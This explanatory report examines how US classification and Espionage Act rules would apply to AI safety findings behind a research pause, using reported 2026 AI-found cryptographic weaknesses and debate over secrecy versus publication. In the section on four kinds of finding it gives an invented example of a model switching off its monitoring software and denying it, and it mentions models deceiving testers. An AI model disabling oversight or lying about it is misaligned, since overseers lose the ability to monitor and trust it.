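# Classification of AI Safety Findings Under National-Security Secrecy Rules

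## What classification is and what an AI developer might need to explain

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, partly to learn whether they could help someone cause serious harm and whether they behave as intended. A safety finding is a result that bears on whether a system is safe to build or release. If a finding is bad enough, the developer may pause, meaning it stops or delays a line of research, a training run or a release. Customers, regulators and other AI companies will then want to know why. If a government treats the finding as a national-security secret, the developer may have no lawful way to explain its reason for pausing, even if the reason is good.

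A version of this problem arose in 2026, when the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work that might lead to the breaking of widely used encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that their models had found weaknesses but declined to publish the methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). How often a developer will end up in that position depends on what secrecy law covers, which is less than the everyday use of "classified" suggests.

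### How information becomes classified

Classification is a government's formal decision that information is secret and that only people it has approved may see it. President Barack Obama set the present US rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, publishes and oversees. Under these rules, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", the power to make the initial decision that something is secret. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, among them cryptology, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security, and weapons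 of mass destruction. The official must also reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

The authority to classify information belongs to the President and Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. Nobody at a private AI company can classify a result, however alarming it is. If an employee of a government contractor or grantee produces something that seems to need classifying, the employee must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has thirty days to decide.

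The ownership condition is awkward to apply to AI. When a company tests its own model on its own computers with its own money, the government neither owns nor commissioned the resulting information. Classification would have to rest on government "control" of that information, a term the order does not define.

Classified information is Confidential if its disclosure would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must not classify it. Every classification decision also needs an end date. The default is ten years, but officials may set a term of up to twenty-five years if the material is sensitive enough. Longer terms are allowed only for such things as the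 identity of a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, but it does not give access to all of it. Under Executive Order 13526, a reader must have a favourable ruling on eligibility, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and have a "need to know". A need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the reader requires the particular information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. A company's wish to make its own product safer does not obviously meet that requirement.

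The practice goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, people on the project could have information only if they needed it for their job, and only as much of it as the job required. Civilian scientists had adopted a similar practice earlier in the war, largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets.

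The limits described here rest on presidential authority, so a President can rewrite them, which makes them less fixed than limits in a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) cites a 1997 commission's finding that a new classification order had followed nearly every change of party in the White House over the previous fifty years.

Ordinary information is "born in the open", as Zhang and Henderson put it in *AI "Born Secret"?*, and becomes secret only when an official classifies it. But under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

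### Penalties after disclosure and bans before it

Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees who disclose classified information face administrative sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access. No single US statute makes every unauthorised disclosure a crime, as the legislative attorneys Mulligan and Elsea explain in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023). Prosecutors mostly rely on the Espionage Act of 1917. Wilfully passing national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison. So does knowingly disclosing classified information about codes, ciphers or cryptographic systems, if the disclosure harms the United States or benefits a foreign government at its expense. Giving defence information to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe it will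 injure the United States or help another country, can bring a life sentence and in some circumstances death.

Mulligan and Elsea note that the Espionage Act can cover information that no agency has marked as classified, though courts have required that the government kept it closely held. They also report that, up to 2023, no defendant had won an acquittal by arguing that the public interest in the information justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. An engineer who leaked the reason for a pause could not count on that argument to win an acquittal.

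A prior restraint, by contrast, is a government ban on speech before publication. US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In 1971 the government sued to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, so the newspapers were free to print the study even though it was still classified. The government may therefore fail to win a court order silencing a company in advance, while the company's staff still have to think about prosecution afterwards.

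### Four kinds of safety finding

Developers stop work for quite different sorts of reason. It helps to sort the findings into four kinds, with an invented example of each:

- a usable dangerous method: a working procedure, devised by a model, for breaking a cipher that banks rely on
- a measured dangerous capability: a test in which novices using the model complete most of the steps needed to grow a lethal virus
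- evidence of misbehaviour by the model: logs in which the model switches off its monitoring software and then denies having done so
- the bare conclusion that work should stop: a statement that the company has ended a training run because it does not think it safe to go on

A finding that describes a dangerous method easily meets three of the four conditions for classification. Almost all of it is hazardous detail, meaning the part that would help someone cause harm. The permitted subjects include cryptology and weapons of mass destruction, and an official can describe the damage in one sentence by saying that whoever reads the document can carry out the attack. The ownership condition may still be in doubt if a private company made the discovery.

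A measured capability is a harder case, because a test score doesn't tell anyone how to make anything, but it can still be worth hiding. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily withheld a report on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American figure.

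The US government already treats some AI testing in this way. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced models, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*. A developer whose model did alarmingly well on such a test might not be free to publish the result. But most capability scores are less useful for deciding what to do than the graphite figure was. They show roughly how much help a model gives, and a hostile reader would still need the model.

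Findings about a model's misbehaviour fit the classification rules poorly. If a company reports that its model deceived its testers, the company looks bad and other developers learn something useful, but it is hard to say how the national defence has been damaged. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

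One exception is when the armed forces use the same model, because its tendency to deceive is then a vulnerability in a military system and falls within a listed category. Another is when the logs contain working attack code that the model wrote. The better course under the order would then be to classify only the code, since agencies must mark which portions of a document are secret.

These limits are weaker than they look. The ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment depends on the classifying official's purpose, and that official is unlikely to record an improper one. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. "Authorized holders" of the information may challenge its status, and agencies must protect them from retribution for doing so. But a citizen without authorized access who suspects that officials have hidden an account of a model's misbehavior cannot use that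 procedure.

The bare conclusion that it is unsafe to continue fits the criteria for classification least well, since it contains no technique or measurement. It could still become secret indirectly, because anyone who paraphrases or summarises classified material must carry its markings forward into the new document. If the finding is classified, "We stopped because the model can break this cipher" restates the secret, while "We stopped because we judged it unsafe to continue" restates almost nothing. Officials may also classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone, so even a short announcement could risk classification if it named the research team, the date and the type of model.

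In some fields, just knowing that a result exists is informative. Announcing that a cipher has a flaw, for example, lets other codebreakers know that it is worth searching for. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless announced that the cryptographic weaknesses existed, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), after consulting the government on what to disclose and when. This is a limited precedent, because the government wanted owners of computer systems to replace vulnerable encryption quickly, and few would have hurried without being told that something was wrong. Officials would have no comparable motive to let a company announce that its model had begun to deceive its testers.

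### Who would want the explanation

Members of the public may need an explanation to protect themselves, as with the move to new encryption, or want one to judge whether a company was right to stop and whether its competitors should stop too. Classification denies them the explanation entirely, because only people who need the information for a governmental function can have access to it, and wanting to understand a company's decision does not qualify.

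Legislators are better placed to disclose classified information, because House and Senate rules let an intelligence committee vote to release what it holds. The committee must notify the President before release. The President then has five days to object, and after a formal objection the question may go to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service found that up to early 2023 the House had apparently used its version of the procedure once, for a 2018 memorandum on surveillance, and the President declassified that document before any vote of the full House. A committee also cannot use the procedure to disclose a finding it has never received.

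Rival developers may be close to the same danger without having recognised it. In the cryptography case, VandeHei reported, at least three companies told the government that they were making faster progress than expected. A warning that names the problem would be very useful to a fourth company. Officials are not allowed to classify information to restrain competition, but a rival's engineers would see a classified finding only if the executive branch chose to give them access.

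Foreign governments are the most difficult audience. Some are allies whose AI companies might agree to pause, and others would use a dangerous method if they obtained it. US officials can share classified information with a foreign government when a statute allows it, the President directs it, or the agency that produced the information consents. A developer has no such authority, and the Espionage Act's heaviest penalties are for disclosure to foreign states. So if a pause would work only with other countries taking part, the developer most needs to convince the governments with which it can least safely share its evidence.

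The developer's own staff also need an explanation, which is easy to overlook because some of them made the discovery. Under need-to-know rules, a colleague on the next team might learn only that a project had ended, and could then repeat the dangerous experiment without knowing the risk. Quist reports that compartmentalisation on the Manhattan Project caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly nearly caused a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

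People outside the company will draw conclusions from a pause whether or not anyone explains it. The public signal is what they can infer about danger from the pause and any explanation of it. A full account lets them check the company's reasoning instead of having to trust its conclusion. If the company says nothing, they have to guess whether it stopped because of a danger or for some commercial reason.

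## The 2026 pause in AI cryptography research

Outsiders have had to infer even that the pause happened. According to press reports, three companies stopped work in the autumn of 2026, but none of them confirmed it when Reuters asked in December. The public record consists mostly of anonymous sources and carefully worded statements, although it begins with findings that Anthropic published in full.

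### The attacks Anthropic published in July

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that most encryption relies on mathematical operations that seem much easier to carry out than to reverse, though nobody has proved this.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had devised. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, but in about 60 hours Mythos found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

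The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the weakened form has seven. Researchers study it to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best earlier attacks, but they remain far too slow to use. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer called the gain a modest improvement on work from 2013.

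Each result cost roughly $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's list prices. The person who worked with the model on HAWK was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave it project-management advice. The model found its AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. A company can therefore have an alarming result for weeks without knowing whether it is right, and may have to decide whom to tell before it does.

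The decision to publish these two results was fairly easy. Both papers consist largely of working methods, which in most fields would be the hazardous detail, but nobody had deployed HAWK and the AES attack did not work on the full cipher, so no software in use had to change. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and industry partners. It then released both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's reasoning on AES.

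Anthropic's researchers asked in the same post how people should react if a model found flaws in systems "where attacks do have an immediate real-world impact". They thought the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. They also said they had begun to examine other schemes and hoped to publish more results soon.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The situation they had asked about arose within months, if it had not arisen already. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they have not said exactly when they found them. VandeHei traces private talks between the companies and the administration back to the summer, so the first reports could have reached officials around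 the time of the HAWK announcement.

VandeHei gives the most specific account available of what the companies told officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI developers on testing. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

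Cryptographers outside the companies had less information but were also worried. In October, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that it said an internal model had produced. According to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, some leading cryptographers feared what further advances of this kind might do to their algorithms.

Officials were therefore responding partly to a forecast of danger. The companies could only learn whether the forecast was right by continuing the research, which might produce the very attack that officials feared. One worry among intelligence officials, VandeHei reported, was that China would steal the work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. Keeping the results secret would not fully address that worry, because spies could still steal them, but stopping the research would leave no newer results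 to steal.

### The pauses, and where the accounts differ

The pauses became public in a different order from that in which they reportedly happened. The first to become public was OpenAI's, which The Information reported on 30 November in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. He also told them to keep any such work "need-to-know", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*. Chen's reason was that a breakthrough could do more damage than the software flaws that force many websites to install emergency fixes. OpenAI declined to comment.

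The NSA's role became public three days later in the *New York Times*. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper reported that the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt the work. The agency also wanted them to confine any further research to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with it.

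On 6 December, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused as the administration asked. The same day, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that all three had paused at the NSA's request. The story also ran in Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Both sources said that Google had effectively halted its cryptography research in November, and one said that Anthropic had been in "a holding pattern" since October.

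The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's pause, because reporters at The Information saw Chen's internal message. The *New York Times* and Reuters both reported Anthropic's pause, although its October date comes from a single source. Only Reuters had reported Google's pause by 7 December. VandeHei doubted whether everyone complied. His sources may only have known less than Reuters' did, but his doubt is a reason not to treat the Google claim as settled.

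The dates don't quite match either. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA made its request "in recent weeks", which is a loose way to describe October. Anthropic may have begun to hold back before it received a formal request, or the agency may have approached the companies at different times. No published account settles this, and the companies are withholding the dates of the discoveries.

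A larger disagreement is over what "pause" means. Reuters' sources described something close to a full stop, while the *New York Times* described a request under which a small group in contact with the NSA could continue some research. Chen's need-to-know instruction would fit the second account. If the companies stopped completely, nobody in them is learning more about how weak the cryptography is. If a small team continued, the companies and the NSA may know considerably more now than they did in October, while everyone else knows only that work has "paused".

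Anthropic's own conduct shows that the pause did not cover all publication. On 30 November, the day of the first OpenAI report, it announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had first shown the results to the government and to a panel of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported the panel's comment that the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

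Within the same few months, Anthropic published one set of results about widely adopted standards and withheld another, most likely because the two differed in practical effect. The published method doesn't bring anyone closer to reading other people's messages, and it gives the designers of new standards something to examine while they can still make changes. Anthropic has said much less about the withheld weaknesses, but they concern systems that people already depend on and were serious enough for the government to issue a warning.

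### The warning and the joint statement

On 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber director and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, jointly warned that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies added that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", although an NSA notice of the same day called them "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

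The agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It also published guidance on finding and removing several older kinds of encryption, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not state in the guidance that anyone had broken or weakened these older kinds, and the government had never approved them for national security systems. Readers could not tell from the list which algorithms the AI companies had found weaknesses in.

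Some people outside the government and the AI companies knew more. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that day in a statement urging organisations to hurry. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments. Prince's advice was more specific than anything published by the companies that made the discoveries.

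Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December confirming that the government's warning had referred to their discoveries. They said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics", which means that programmers cannot fix them by correcting their code and users will need different algorithms. They also said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's recently published work on those standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies committed to moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the same change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

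The companies kept back the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said so. They also left out several things without drawing attention to them:

- which algorithms are weak, and by how much
- how much computing power an attack would need
- which models found the weaknesses
- whether either company had paused its research, or had received a request to do so

The last omission matters most for understanding the pause. Someone who read only the joint statement would learn that two companies had found something serious and were being careful with it, but not that the research had stopped. The companies wrote about testing their models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense and called it "best practice". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries, which is odd in a statement from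 companies that had reportedly just slowed theirs. Reuters read the statement as a hint of behind-the-scenes tension with the government.

Anthropic and OpenAI described their dealings with officials as "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Consultation usually implies that the companies kept the final decision, but the phrase could also describe an agreement not to publish anything the NSA objected to, and nothing in the statement rules that out. The companies added that they had emphasised "the need to move responsibly and quickly", which suggests that they had argued for an early announcement. VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected, so officials may have accepted that argument and acted on it faster than the companies had planned for.

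OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct on a podcast released the next day. He called codebreaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it, and did not claim the same for other kinds of dangerous findings.

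### The rules the NSA is weighing

The NSA wants something firmer than requests. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, it has shown the companies proposed rules with three main elements.

People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking. Other measures would limit how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

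The clearance rule would be the biggest change from current practice. Classification controls who may read a result, but this rule would control who may work on the problem, possibly before any result existed. Private-sector staff often need clearances when they do sensitive work for the government, but Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues.

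A first look would initially change less in practice. Anthropic gave the government advance copies of its July papers, and both companies reported the later weaknesses without any known legal duty to do so. But a company could no longer decide which findings were worth reporting. A first look might also help officials meet the ownership condition for classification. If every significant finding had to go to the NSA before anyone else saw it, officials could argue that the government controlled the information. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

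The companies have already moved some way towards the limits on users. They said in the joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. It will be difficult to decide what counts as such help, because people who test ciphers to improve them ask a model much the same questions as people who want to break them.

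Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends these proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, rather than the NSA, has traditionally guarded against the spread of American cryptography. A clearance rule would be the strictest US limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when officials tried, and eventually failed, to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that her outlet could not independently verify the Reuters report.

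The NSA's reviews of unreleased models also give it influence over these companies. VandeHei reported that the reviews are more thorough than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and could not say why officials keep it quiet. The published accounts do not connect the reviews to the pause. But a company that expects the government to examine its next model has a reason to agree when the government asks it to stop a line of research, even if it could legally refuse.

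No press report up to 7 December 2026 describes a formal classification order covering the findings or the research. The only mention of classification in those reports comes from a Reuters source, who says that some non-American cryptographers may have their own work classified. The joint statement also reads more like voluntary restraint. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "we have restricted access to these findings", and they presented the decision not to publish as their own. An unreported order could still exist, particularly if it covered only the methods and left the companies free to announce that the weaknesses existed. On the available evidence, though, three competing companies kept the matter out of the press for months because the government asked them to, and perhaps because each of them thought it was sensible.

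## Three views on classifying the findings behind a pause

A company can refuse a request to keep a dangerous finding secret, so officials who want to be sure of secrecy need a binding rule. The NSA's draft rules suggest that it may want one. People disagree about whether the government should have that power over the findings that lead a developer to pause. Some want the state to classify them, some want the developer to publish them, and others want the conclusions published but the methods withheld.

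Few people on any side have addressed this exact question. Most were talking about codebreaking, secret AI projects or dangerous knowledge in general, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a developer that has stopped work and wants to explain why. Whether to do the research is also a separate question from whether to publish its results, since someone can think it foolish to stop studying a dangerous subject and still accept that some of the results should stay private.

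### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

He distinguished several types of hazard. A data hazard lies in specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without such detail. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs, and sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough to set others to work. An attention hazard can arise even when the idea is already public. Attackers must search among countless ways to do harm, and defenders who openly discuss their worst weaknesses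 shorten that search. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen an adversary, for example when spies copy a weapon that we invented.

Details such as a working attack on a cipher are mostly a data hazard, but just knowing that the cipher has a flaw can still be an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

Bostrom also considered what a technological leader should do if it cannot keep secrets for long. If a country can hide only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, inventing new generations faster would do little for its lead and would bring both countries sooner to more destructive weapons. The leader might do better to advance at the slowest pace that preserves an acceptable lead. This gives a reason to pause that doesn't depend on secrecy working well. Bostrom lists investing less in the discovery of certain information among the possible responses to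 a hazard.

He did not argue for classification. He wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since ignorance has dangers of its own. He warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He ended by setting out two opposed policies, steering research away from dangerous subjects and committing firmly to open inquiry, and said it was not easy to tell which was better, so people on all sides of the present argument can use his categories.

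### The case for classifying the finding

Put as an argument, the case runs like this:

1. Nobody can take back a dangerous finding after publishing it.
2. Foreign governments can steal findings that a company protects with ordinary commercial security.
3. A company is badly placed to weigh the risk to a whole country, and has commercial reasons to get it wrong.
4. The state has the expertise and the authority to weigh that risk.
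5. So the state should decide who may see the finding, and the law should back its decision.

The first premise is especially strong for cryptography. Systems move to new algorithms so slowly that anyone who obtained a practical attack today could use it against some of them for years.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case about theft in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can. He argued that the leading American laboratories treated security as an afterthought, that the Chinese state could steal their most important secrets, and that companies would need the government's help to prevent this. He was concerned with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the technical insights behind them. His argument also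 applies to a method for breaking a cipher, which is easy to copy and immediately useful. It applies less well to a log in which a model lies to its testers, because a thief could do little with the log.

Some people who guard these companies apparently share his worry. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a write-up of an interview with the AI forecaster, reports that security experts at major laboratories told him the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated the laboratories and could take anything it really wanted. The account is second-hand and the experts are unnamed, but it matches the fear that VandeHei found among intelligence officials.

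Sam Altman has most directly supported the state's right to decide. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes more of the podcast in which he backed government control of codebreaking research. He thought officials were also right to decide the order of events and how algorithms get verified, and he expected them to "set the plan and the rules of engagement".

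Altman also said he expected many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current cryptography, so he can't be counting on secrecy to hide the flaws permanently. His argument makes most sense as one about timing, because someone has to get the people who maintain browsers and banking systems to act before attackers do, and no single company can direct all of them. He said he knew of no immediate crisis but thought changing encryption would be hard.

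VandeHei's description of the NSA supports the premise about expertise. He calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models for dangerous abilities and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The agency presumably also has a better idea than any company of what foreign codebreakers already know, which is important when deciding whether a secret is worth keeping.

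Bostrom offers some support for taking the decision away from researchers. He wrote that scholars are very likely to be biased towards thinking their own field deserves promotion, and that less prejudiced outsiders should therefore help decide which research to encourage and which to impede. But the outsiders he had in mind included the democratic public, and officials who classify a finding would exclude most of the public from the decision.

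None of this is an explicit call to classify the reason for a pause. Altman endorsed government control over one kind of research as a special case, and Aschenbrenner wrote about commercial secrets companies already wanted to keep. The case for classification is strongest when limited to usable methods in fields the state already understands, such as codebreaking and nuclear physics. Supporters would have to accept that the public may never learn why a developer stopped, but they can reply that most people don't need to know the reason to be protected.

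### The case for publishing the finding

The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian expected the NSA's plan to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, in a story that Geo News carried. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the pause had lost Anthropic nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the American lead in this line of work.

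Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, bases her objection to the pause on the history of that field. People trust a cipher because many capable researchers have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence has to rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny, so researchers should welcome the discovery of flaws. She doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories".

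Goldwasser supports responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can repair a flaw and give them time before telling the public. She welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but opposes slowing the research itself. She states in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Anthropic's November paper shows why defenders may need more than a warning. The post-quantum standards it examined rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. Some of these standards use lattices with extra mathematical structure, which makes the keys shorter. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expected designers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which the attack apparently leaves intact,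 and to accept longer keys. A designer told only that someone had a new attack on lattices would not know that this option was still open.

Aaronson said he did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as rumours began, since the attack posed no imminent threat. By then the secret was already leaking. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title, a scrambled fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known the title without revealing it at the time. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched the hash. Specialists could tell from the title roughly what Anthropic had found.

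Some advocates of publication worry more about the people who would hold the secrets. Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives two examples from the history of encryption in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt communications while the government held keys to decrypt them. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. Castro's second example is Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm for generating cryptographic keys. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 exposed the NSA's secret influence on the official standard that contained it, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

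Officials were mistaken about the safety of their own Clipper Chip design, and an outsider caught the mistake. Dual_EC_DRBG is more troubling because the NSA had worked in secret to weaken protection that other people relied on. The agency still breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If it alone knew of a new flaw, it would have a reason to use the flaw as well as a reason to get it fixed.

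Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the worry about secrecy to AI as a whole in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicts that a company that builds one will try to hide it for some months and the White House will probably help. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system could be trusted. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that its overseers wrongly believe is trustworthy.

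He also says that under secrecy, once the project's leaders have persuaded the President that the technology is dangerous and must stay out of Chinese hands, the President will at first assume that any employee who raises the alarm is a traitor. Even if the system turned out to be trustworthy, the few people who controlled it would hold unprecedented power and might be tempted to keep that power.

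Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race to build AGI. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would learn of a secret project even if the American public did not. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He estimates that openness would bring between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety analysis. His proposals include public reports of companies' internal test scores and monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers to the models that companies use internally. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less confident in the particular policies than in the argument for openness.

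The arguments for publication fit together as follows:

1. People who protect computer systems, or who have to decide whether to trust an AI developer, need the facts behind a warning.
2. A small group working in secret will make errors that outsiders would catch, and may abuse what it knows.
3. Capable adversaries will steal the finding or discover it for themselves.
4. So secrecy does more harm to the public than to its adversaries, and the developer should publish as soon as the people who can repair the damage have had time to act.

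Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner agree that Chinese spies can steal whatever they like from the laboratories, but they draw opposite conclusions. Aschenbrenner wants much stronger security, while Kokotajlo sees little point in secrets kept only from the American public. Both could be right about the laboratories as they are now. They differ over whether better security could keep out a determined government, and whether it would justify the loss of outside scrutiny.

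Soghoian, Goldwasser and Castro were arguing about attacks on encryption, where publishing a method can do real damage, while Kokotajlo was mostly concerned with evidence that a model is not trustworthy, which is much less useful to an attacker. His argument is probably the strongest for publishing the reason for a pause when that reason is the model's own misbehaviour.

### The case for publishing the conclusion and withholding the method

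In March 2026, researchers at Google and several outside colleagues published an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies, but they did not publish the algorithm. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that progress has made it prudent to stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks. They also think it essential to keep publishing trustworthy estimates of the resources such attacks need, because otherwise nobody will know how close the threat is or feel much urgency about defending against it.

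They estimated that the attack would need about 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. They expected the whole machine to need fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and to finish the attack in minutes. Nobody has built a machine that large, but a bank or a cryptocurrency developer can compare these figures with existing hardware and plan accordingly, without knowing how the attack works.

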